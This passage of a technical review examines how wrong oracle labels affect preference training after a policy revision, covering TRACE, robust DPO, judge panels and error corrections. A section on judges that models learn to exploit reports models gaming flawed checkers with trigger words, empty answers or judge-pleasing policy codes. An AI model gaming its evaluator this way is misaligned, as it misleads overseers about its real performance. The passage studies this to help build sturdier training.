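The project's summary of the test describes the noise only as "flipped triage labels", which is ambiguous because a triage label has three possible values. The same nominal noise level could be mild or severe, depending on how the labels were changed. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs that illustrated triage errors, flipping 10% of the individual verdicts would leave 38% of the Invert set wrong. Moving 10% of the pairs to another set at random would leave 33% of it wrong, and reversing 10% of the pairs within each set would leave 10% wrong.

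Flipping a pair's label between Punish and Retain would change TRACE's training but not DPO-Gold's data. In a Punish pair, both responses break the new policy. TRACE suppresses both, but the relabelling step leaves the pair in its old order for DPO-Gold. DPO-Gold, the supposed upper bound, therefore learns to prefer one violation to another on every Punish pair.

The repository includes code for robust DPO, which Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared with TRACE, but the repository's noise table covers only the three methods above. The table therefore can't show whether TRACE handles flipped labels better than a method designed for them.

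Sen Sharma and colleagues removed one component of TRACE at a time, and the version without triage gives some idea of how much the labels matter. It suppresses both responses in every pair, as if the oracle had flagged everything. On PKU-SafeRLHF with Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was 58.1% without triage and 70.7% with the full method. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.2% in both cases, and attacks succeeded slightly less often without triage (24.6% against 27.3%). A developer who monitored only general knowledge and resistance to attacks would not have noticed that the training had ignored the labels.

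### Scoring with the judge that made the labels

The labels in the 0% row come from the oracle, so they include its mistakes. If the oracle is wrong on 10% of cases, randomly flipping 20% of the labels brings the share of wrong labels to 26%. The noise test measures the effect of the added flips but not of the original mistakes. GPT-4o may repeat those mistakes when it scores the trained models.

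Suppose a share $T$ of a model's responses truly complies with the new policy, and the scoring judge has false pass rate $a$ and false flag rate $b$. The measured agreement is then

$$M = T(1-b) + (1-T)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{M-a}{1-a-b}.$$

If the judge errs at the same rates on every model, its scores understate the differences between models. With both error rates at 10% ($a = b = 10\%$), TRACE's measured 70.2% corresponds to a true rate of 75.3%, and U2A's 55.8% to 57.3%, so the real gap would be 18 points instead of 14.4.

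However, the error rates may differ between TRACE and U2A. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels has learned from the responses that GPT-4o wrongly passed, so it may produce more like them. For this to explain TRACE's whole lead over U2A, GPT-4o would have to pass about 44% of TRACE's violations but only 10% of U2A's (with $b$ still at 10% for both), which is implausible. It is much more plausible that GPT-4o misreads one clause that covers 5% of the test prompts. The score of a model that learned the misreading could then overstate its compliance by up to five points.

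Some of TRACE's published sample responses seem written more for a judge than for a user. In one example in the preprint, a user asks for help hacking a university's grading system. The retrained model declines and offers lawful study advice under headings such as "Transparency (R1)" and "Source attribution (R4)", where R1 and R4 are the new policy's codes for its requirements. Another response, about civil disobedience, mentions "disrupting public order (S15)", where S15 is the policy's code for social disruption. A user who has never seen the policy would not understand these codes, but they make it easy for a judge to match the response to the policy's requirements.

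The codes probably come from the corrected responses that a language model, given the policy, wrote for the Punish pairs. The examples don't show how often the codes appear or whether they raised the scores. But a judge that mistakes headings for the substantive reasoning the policy requires would wrongly reward those headings at both stages.

### What the human study adds

The project's human preference study is the best check on GPT-4o's scores. Annotators saw a prompt with one unlabelled response from each of DPO-Gold, TRACE and U2A, and chose the one that best followed the new policy. Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the results over three base models.

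| Comparison | PKU-SafeRLHF | SynthValueBench |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE preferred to U2A | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| DPO-Gold preferred to U2A | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| DPO-Gold preferred to TRACE | 68.2% | 74.6% |

Agreement between annotators was good, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.82. The annotators ranked the three methods in the same order as GPT-4o did, so TRACE's advantage over U2A is unlikely to come from GPT-4o favouring its own mistakes. (The project's website says that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap between unlearning and full retraining. The figure is TRACE's win rate against U2A, which doesn't measure that gap.)

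The study is less informative about errors in the labels. Annotators picked the best of three responses, and even the best may break the policy. DPO-Gold and TRACE also learned from the same oracle's verdicts, so if both misapply a clause, comparing them won't reveal it. A misread clause that affects 5% of prompts could lower TRACE's win rate against U2A by at most five points, which nobody would notice without separate results for that clause. Annotators checking responses against the policy might also have found the clause codes persuasive, for the same reason a judge would. The preprint reports no human comparison of models trained on flipped labels, so the noise results depend on automated scores.

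The preprint's account of the study is also confusing. According to the text, the researchers took a model trained under the new policy and realigned it to the old one, but then asked annotators which response best followed the new policy. The stated direction is probably a slip, since the sample responses all show a move to the new policy. If it is accurate, the win rates don't measure how well the realignment worked.

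### Flipped preferences in other experiments

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained models on two tasks with three kinds of noise in the preference data. When less than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of the preferences were already wrong. The often-repeated warning that 10 more points of noise can lower performance by 30 points comes from this study. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained models won more than half of their comparisons, and training became harmful only when the labels were completely random.

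The theory predicts the steep part of the curve. The useful signal is proportional to $1-2e$, so going from no noise to 10% removes a fifth of it, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Most error rates measured for recent judges are well below 40%, so the milder figure is more relevant for scattered mistakes.

An experiment from August 2026 used labels that were wrong much more often. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 human-labelled pairs. The probe then labelled 50,000 more pairs for preference training. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with the original labels only 57% to 62% of the time. (Human annotators agree with one another only about 63%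 of the time on this dataset.)

Models trained with DPO on these poor labels still improved. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model won or tied 80.9% of comparisons with its own starting point, but only 34.4% with a version trained on 50,000 original labels. When Galatolo and Beloucif trained the comparison model on fewer original labels, the two models were equal at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. The rule for random noise gives almost the same range, since 50,000 pairs with 38% to 43% of labels wrong should be as useful as about 1,000 to 2,900 clean ones. This agreement is a little surprising because probe errors are unlikely to be fully random. The results suggest that a huge set of poor labels can be useful, but that a few thousand good ones can replace it.

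Galatolo and Beloucif also compared DPO with three other preference losses and concluded that one of them, IPO, tolerates noisy labels best, but some of their results undermine this conclusion. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on the probe's labels often matched or beat those trained on the original labels, and a small human evaluation gave a similar result. On two other datasets, however, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. If random labels work better than informative ones, the models are probably learning little from the labels, which would make IPO look robust to mistakes in them. The finding would not apply to TRACE anyway, because the loss that TRACE calls IPO is really DPO's.

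### Flips concentrated on one kind of pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* tests errors that are closer to those of a real judge. Its researchers gave each pair a flip score based on features such as response length and how predictable the text is, then reversed the labels on the pairs with the highest scores, so the flips fell on similar pairs. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO and tested it on clean data. The table shows how often the model ranked test pairs correctly and how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred its responses to those of its starting version, with ties counted as half a win.

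| Pairs flipped | HH_Golden: ranked correctly | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: ranked correctly | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, a version of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly stays close to the share the researchers left unchanged. One would expect this if the model learned the wrong order for the affected kind of pair and the right order for everything else. With 20% of pairs flipped at random instead, a model could still learn to rank nearly every test pair correctly.

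The win rate on HH_Golden is more alarming. The trained model beat its starting version 87% of the time, but when trained with 10% of the pairs reversed, it lost about two times in three, even though it still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which is more likely because the winners and losers in HH_Golden come from clearly different distributions. Compliance data may have the same problem, since a refusal and a helpful answer also differ in obvious ways.

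The losses on UltraFeedback were much smaller, and the win rate went back up as noise increased from 20% to 30%. The researchers started each flipping pattern from random settings, so different noise levels may have reversed different kinds of pairs. A small share of concentrated flips can do severe damage, but we can't tell from this experiment how often they will.

It also reports mixed results for robust DPO. With 10% of HH_Golden pairs flipped, robust DPO had a win rate of 82.8%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level, including zero.

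### When a small wrongly retained set matters

False passes leave violations in the Retain set, which is used to keep the model close to its old behaviour. TRACE's ablations suggest that this has little effect on policy agreement on average. When Sen Sharma and colleagues removed the Retain loss, agreement rose only from 70.7% to 71.5%, while the MMLU score fell from 70.2% to 64.1%. The retained pairs, including those wrongly retained, therefore lowered measured agreement by less than one point in total.

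GPT-4o did the scoring for that figure, so it may have passed the same kinds of violations in the evaluation that it passed during triage. The figure also doesn't measure the training signal lost through false passes, because removing the anchor doesn't return the misplaced pairs to the Invert or Punish set. That loss is probably more harmful to the trained model than the anchor's effect on those pairs.

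The harm from missing a violation depends on how many similar violations were caught. In the worked example of triage, 200 of the 7,400 retained pairs have a winner that breaks the new policy. If the 200 are scattered over many clauses, the 1,800 correctly flagged violations cover the same clauses and the model will mostly learn the new rules. If the 200 include every violation of one clause, the model gets no examples of how to apply that clause. The overall share of bad examples is under 3% in both cases, so a limit on that share would not prevent the second.

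### Reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. The reward for each program depended on how many of three unit tests it passed. Training compared programs written for the same problem.

When Plesner and colleagues trained a model with correct test results, it scored 89.0 out of 100 on held-out problems. When they inverted all the results for a random 20% of the groups, its score fell by less than one point. The score fell by two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the uncertainty is larger than some of these losses.

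The pattern of the flips mattered as well as their number. The next table shows the best scores with 10% noise.

| What each flip inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (correct results) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| all results for a group of programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| one test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| all results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| one test result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

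Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but both models did better when a flip affected the whole group, probably because they learn from differences within a group. Suppose a model writes eight correct programs for a problem. If a flip inverts all the results, the eight programs look equally bad and the model learns nothing from them. If each program has its own 10% chance of a flip, the chance that at least one correct program looks worse than the rest is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Training would then push the model away from that program even though it is correct.

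An oracle that misreads a clause often misjudges every response to a prompt in the same direction, and if the misreading persists, it repeats the error on every pass. Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. They drew new flips each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with inverted results on one pass usually had correct ones on the next. Their experiments therefore do not show that a persistent misreading is among the safer kinds of error.

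They also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with the large judge produced about 93% of the improvement that real tests did, and training with the small one about half. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges probably differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as how many.

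### Why the results conflict

In other experiments, the effects of faulty verifiers range from almost no effect to collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of the questions. With both error rates at 30%, the factor $1-a-b$ is 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

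The choice of model explains some of the disagreement. According to Plesner and colleagues, one research group found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with incorrect rewards, while another disputes that noise is harmless. If training partly brings out abilities that Qwen already has, the Qwen results are weak evidence on whether a model can learn something new from bad labels. A revised policy usually requires behaviour that the old training discouraged, so Llama's collapse may be more relevant than Qwen's improvement.

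Training settings also affect how much damage wrong labels do. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, random label flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The researchers had left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the model, and restoring it raised scores under noisy labels by about 6 points. Wrong labels can also harm performance on tasks the model wasn't being trained on. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after the model was trained on mathematics with uncorrected verifier errors.

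The balance between false passes and false flags makes a smaller difference. *Rate or Fate?* tested its theory on programming tasks. With $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false flags and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. The researchers also confirmed that learning reverses once $1-a-b$ falls below zero, including on problems outside the training set.

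Faulty verifiers can also distort the training reward without changing the model much. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. A developer who relied on the training reward would have mistaken this inflation for improvement.

### Judges that models learn to exploit

The worst outcomes in Gupta and Joshi's review come from false passes that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half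 the time, because using it brought too little reward compared with solving the problem.

LLM judges have triggers that nobody planted. In one study, the judge tended to accept responses that consisted only of the opening phrase of an argument. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Some failures are less obvious. A model trained against a judge of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses, which suggests that much of the gain came from style.

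Rewards make a successful trick more common, as with the educational disclaimer, and even a very rare trick can become common quickly. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that always causes the oracle to wrongly approve it. If each update raised the phrase's odds by 5%, its share would grow from 0.1% to 50% in about 142 updates. An audit of 500 responses before training would have a 61% chance of finding no examples.

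The oracle's error rates can also worsen without a deliberate trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, perhaps because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. For triage, this affects evaluation more than labelling, because the retrained model writes new kinds of responses that error rates measured on the old ones may not apply to.

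TRACE avoids most of this danger because it trains on verdicts that never change, but a developer can still reintroduce a milder form of it. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one that GPT-4o scores highest is selecting partly for compliance and partly for responses that GPT-4o wrongly passes. Using that model's responses as the next round's data, with GPT-4o as the oracle again, recreates the feedback loop at a slower pace.

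## Ways to reduce or correct the oracle's errors

A developer can try to prevent labelling errors, find them afterwards, or train in a way that tolerates them. Most remedies researchers have tested work better on scattered errors than on errors that recur on one clause of the policy.

### Splitting the policy into rules

An oracle's verdicts are easier to check if someone first turns the policy into short rules. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) did this for Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires companies to report on slavery risks in their supply chains. A model judged whether a sentence from a company's statement met a reporting criterion. For the approval criterion, the rules accept approval by the board but not by a delegate, and reject vague wording.

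One study trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Part of the reward came from another model, the Compliance Alignment Judge, which scored how well the trained model's reasoning applied the rules. The trained model averaged an F1 score of 0.639 over nine criteria, compared with 0.559 for a version trained without the judge's score.

Extra training may explain part of this gain. The version without the judge trained for at most 2,000 steps, and the full model continued from there for another 5,000. Both versions had the rules in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what splitting a policy achieves by itself. On SafePyramid, though, judging one rule at a time helped GPT-5.5 with exceptions. The full model's average also beat GPT-4o's 0.617, but GPT-4o did better on five of the nine criteria, and the full model's lead comes entirely from the criterion on describing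 risks. Part of the reward depended on human labels, which a developer doesn't have just after revising a policy.

Written rules make a verdict easier to trace. Five volunteers compared the trained model's reasoning with GPT-4o's and preferred the trained model's 74.1% of the time. But Xu and colleagues warn that incomplete or ambiguous rules can make the judge's scores inconsistent. In one published mistake, the model accepted a statement approved by "the boards of the three reporting entities", although the human label marks it as non-compliant. The paper's summary of the rules allows approval by each entity's board, so the model may have been right.

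### Panels of judges

Taking the majority of several verdicts removes errors only when the judges make different mistakes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for flaws in software design proposals, provides a test of this with judges from autumn 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each decided three times whether an agent's answer met each item on a checklist drawn from expert reviews. Two people independently labelled 852 of these items.

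| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| A single verdict with one person, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine verdicts with one reviewer | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| Majority of nine verdicts with the other reviewer | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine verdicts with both, where the two people agreed | 95.8% | 0.89 |

On the 89 items where the two people differed, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so no judge can average more than 50% agreement with them. The overall figures imply that a single verdict matched the people on about 94.6% of the 763 items where they agreed. The majority of nine verdicts matched them on 95.8%, so using nine verdicts removed only about a fifth of the mismatches. If the verdicts' errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on less than one in 10,000 items. Most of the remaining mismatches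 must be mistakes that the judges share or items that both people got wrong.

Collecting nine verdicts per response would increase TRACE's verdicts on PKU-SafeRLHF from 40,000 to 360,000. Using models from three companies probably helps more than running each model repeatedly, since a majority vote over five passes of LongCat-2.0 did no better than a single pass.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns against merging several people's ratings into one label when testing judges or panels. Merging them often makes automated judges seem to match or surpass people on items where the raters disagree. Reporting results separately for the items on which people agree, as SLR-Eval does, avoids this problem.

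### Debate over a proposed label

Judges may also miss less if they have to respond to an argument. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses debate to create labelled examples for a new rule, then trains a small classifier on them. The classifier can serve as an oracle for that rule and takes little compute to run.

GPT-5-mini writes a borderline case to fit a chosen label. An "advocate" defends the label to two judges, also GPT-5-mini, and never changes its position. The judges can change their verdicts in a second round after reading the arguments. If both accept the label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini rewrites the case to meet their objections, and the debate restarts.

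A classifier trained on these cases was right on 85% of a human-labelled test set. Accuracy fell to 58% when Mazza and Levi skipped the check, and to 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. They did not compare debate with two judges voting without an advocate, so the gain may come mostly from rejecting doubtful cases.

One debate was about a chatbot's explanation of what a vaccine adjuvant is. One judge classified the explanation as health advice, then changed its verdict after reading the argument that the explanation recommended nothing. That argument improved the label, but the advocate would have argued just as firmly for a wrong label. The debate could also fail to correct a misreading that GPT-5-mini always makes, because the same model plays every role.

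Triage is harder than BARRED's task because the oracle has to label each response as it stands and can't rewrite it to fit a label. A developer could have the advocate defend the oracle's first verdict and ask a person to decide when the judges object, but BARRED's results don't show how well that would work. The results are more encouraging for building a new oracle, since a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano did at least as well as GPT-5-mini on all four human-labelled tests, although each test had only 112 to 200 examples. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, a company with a commercial interest in such tools.

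### Sending uncertain cases to people

An oracle can decline to decide some cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes a judge for choosing the best of several responses. It first draws up a shortlist that has a chosen probability of containing the response people prefer. It picks a response from the shortlist if a statistical test certifies the choice, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to someone else.

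The shortlist comes from conformal prediction, which here needs a set of human-labelled examples and the oracle's score for each of the two possible labels. Suppose a developer has 999 labelled examples and wants the shortlist to contain the correct label 95% of the time. The developer ranks the scores that the oracle gave to the correct labels and uses the 50th lowest as the threshold. For a new response, the shortlist includes every label that scores at or above the threshold. If exactly one label qualifies, the developer keeps the oracle's verdict, and otherwise a person decides.

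This works because a new response from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the score of its correct label falls below the threshold at most 50 times in 1,000.

The 95% guarantee is only an average over all responses, including those sent to people. If people decide 20% of the cases, all the errors can fall on the other 80%, where up to 6.25% of the labels may then be wrong. The guarantee also averages over compliant and non-compliant responses, so if only 2% of responses are violations, an oracle could confidently label every violation compliant and still meet it. Calibrating separately on compliant and non-compliant examples would prevent this but would require enough labelled violations. Even then, the oracle could still misapply a rare clause every time.

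The examples must also be labelled under the new policy, so each revision requires a new set. Simply escalating cases where the oracle appears uncertain provides no guarantee, and it misses confident mistakes, such as those among CompOrca's unanimous verdicts.

### Auditing each training set

Human review after labelling can catch mistakes that the oracle made confidently, if it covers the right data. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs with 10% error rates, the oracle sends 1,300 pairs to Invert and 1,300 to Punish. If people review all 2,600 without making mistakes, they find 980 misplaced pairs, or one for every 2.7 they read. Once these are corrected, both conflict sets contain only pairs that belong there. But 200 pairs with a non-compliant winner remain in Retain, so each conflict set still lacks 100 of its 1,000 pairs.

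Finding those 200 would mean reading all 7,400 pairs that the oracle sent to Retain, or 37 for each misplaced pair. A developer with a limited budget should therefore review the conflict sets more heavily but also take a random sample from Retain. A sample of 300 would contain about eight misplaced pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 5.2% for the share misplaced, or 100 to 380 pairs in all of Retain.

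A pattern in those eight pairs can be more useful than the estimate. If six of them involve the same clause, the developer can search Retain for that clause's topic and relabel the matching pairs. If the sample had no misplaced pairs, the true share would probably be below 1%. But 1% of Retain is 74 pairs, which could include every example of a rare clause.

Auditors should judge both responses in each pair without seeing the oracle's verdicts. Because they sample the sets at different rates, the developer must weight each set's results by its size when estimating error rates for the whole dataset.

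### Correcting the violation rate

The weighted audit also gives the share of violations in the audited data. For new data, such as responses from the retrained model, the developer may have only the oracle's verdicts. If its false pass and false flag rates are known, the earlier formula for a model's true compliance rate, rewritten for violations, can correct the total. With $f$ for the share of responses that the oracle flags and $p$ for the true share of violations, it becomes

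$$p = \frac{f-b}{1-a-b}.$$

With $f$ = 12%, $a$ = 10% and $b$ = 5%, the corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates and notes that the judge must do better than random guessing.

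The formula corrects the total number of violations but doesn't change any individual label. In this example, the oracle flags 1,200 of 10,000 responses, of which probably about 741 are real violations and 459 are false flags. The formula doesn't identify which flags are false, so the developer can't use it to clean training data.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because $a$ and $b$ come from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin of error is

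$$\frac{1.96}{1-a-b}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0}},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the oracle judged, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of violations and compliant responses that people labelled. With 100 of each and a very large $n$, the margin is 4.6 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about false flags, because most responses are compliant. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would assign about 168 to compliant responses and 32 to violations, which reduces the margin to 3.7 points.

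If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and counted the violations, they could estimate the violation rate without an oracle, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if both of the oracle's error rates are 10%, the correction is more precise than a direct count only when the violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. Below that range, the correction's main advantage is that the developer can reuse the same human labels for new data.

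That reuse is safe only if the oracle's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this method assumes constant rates. They also set the estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 classified fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, because the formula would have given a negative number.

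Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can fail badly. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Judge | Gemma's lead by raw verdicts | Lead after correction with one set of error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 points | −33.0 points |
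| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 points | −21.8 points |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the correction made the error larger. Both judges assessed Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. For Mistral Large, $1-a-b$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction also magnifies any mismatch because it divides by a small number.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts. It ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at about 14 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting $1-a-b$ for each model and the difference between models before trusting any correction. The same check would matter when comparing TRACE with U2A on GPT-4o's scores.

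A correction can't help when the oracle flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes a batch with no flags. Only independent human labels could show whether the batch contained no violations or the judge missed them all.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Some errors will survive any affordable audit, but the training loss can allow for them. Robust DPO does this with a known flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss for which an upper limit is enough. With $h = \beta\,\Delta(y_w, y_l)$ and an assumed flip rate $e$, the loss is

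$$-\log\frac{\exp(h)+c}{\exp(h)+1}, \qquad c = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

When $e$ is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Otherwise it equals, apart from a constant, $-\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(h) + e\,\sigma(-h)\big]$. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label if labels are flipped with probability $e$. Training therefore doesn't force the model to fit a surprising label that is probably a mistake.

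At the start of training, when $h$ is 0, the gradient on a pair has strength 0.5 under DPO and 0.30 under the new loss with $e$ = 20%. If the model comes to disagree strongly with a label, so that $h$ is −3, the strength rises to 0.95 under DPO but falls to 0.12 under the new loss.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best model stays the same if the true flip rate is below the assumed one. The proof assumes that every pair has one right order. They extend it to flip rates that vary between pairs, but the assumed rate must be at least as high as the highest true rate and stay below 50%. If an oracle reverses every pair that involves a particular exception, the flip rate for those pairs is 100%, so no permitted assumed rate is high enough.

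They tested the loss on a dialogue dataset (HH) and a summarisation dataset (TL;DR), reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama-3.2-3B to its starting version. Dr. DPO is another noise-tolerant method.

| Method | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
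| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| New loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

All three noise-tolerant methods do much better than DPO here, and the choice among them matters less. The new loss scores highest in four of the six columns, but Dr. DPO beats it by nearly six points on TL;DR when 40% of labels are reversed.

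Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, estimate the flip rate during training. If the current model gives the labelled order a probability $q$, and the estimated reliability of the labeller is $r$, the probability that the label is right is

$$w = \frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)(1-r)}.$$

With $r$ = 0.9, a label with a 50% probability under the model gets $w$ = 0.9, and one with a 10% probability gets $w$ = 0.5. Training weights the labelled order by $w$ and the reverse order by $1-w$, and updates $r$ toward the average $w$. For a fixed $r$ and the DPO loss, the gradient equals that of Wang and colleagues' loss with $e = 1-r$. The two methods differ mainly in how they obtain the flip rate.

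RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of response quality, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The gain depends on the starting value of $r$. The Mistral result came from starting at 0.9, and the other three values Cao and colleagues tried gave win rates of 30.9% to 31.4%.

The RE-PO paper warns that the method could trust the wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned. A policy revision can create this situation, because the starting model still follows the old policy. Some preference losses, such as SimPO, compare the responses' probabilities directly, so the model initially favours many responses that won under the old policy. RE-PO would then treat a correct reversal as a probable mistake. DPO is safer here because it measures changes from the starting model, so it initially favours neither response.

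Both methods treat labels as less reliable when they conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. They can therefore flag correct labels for rare exceptions as errors and fail to catch a misreading that the oracle makes consistently.

A developer who has to choose a flip rate will find little guidance in general figures. Wang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both cite a typical range of 20% to 40% for preference datasets, but Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, found a much wider spread:

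| Dataset | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% |
| SHP | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, software that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. They therefore measure how well a classifier can predict the labels, which differs somewhat from how many are wrong. Labels that depend on taste raise the estimate, but consistent mistakes barely affect it because a classifier can learn them. The high estimate for HH-RLHF fits the low agreement between people on that dataset. The estimate for PKU-SafeRLHF gives no information about the accuracy of an oracle's labels under a revised policy.

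Pan and colleagues also propose a way to train reward models that leaves out examples whose labels disagree with those of similar examples. After they added noise to PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. The benefit to a language model trained with those rewards was smaller, with Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench rising from 0.727 to 0.745. They acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow a consistent pattern.
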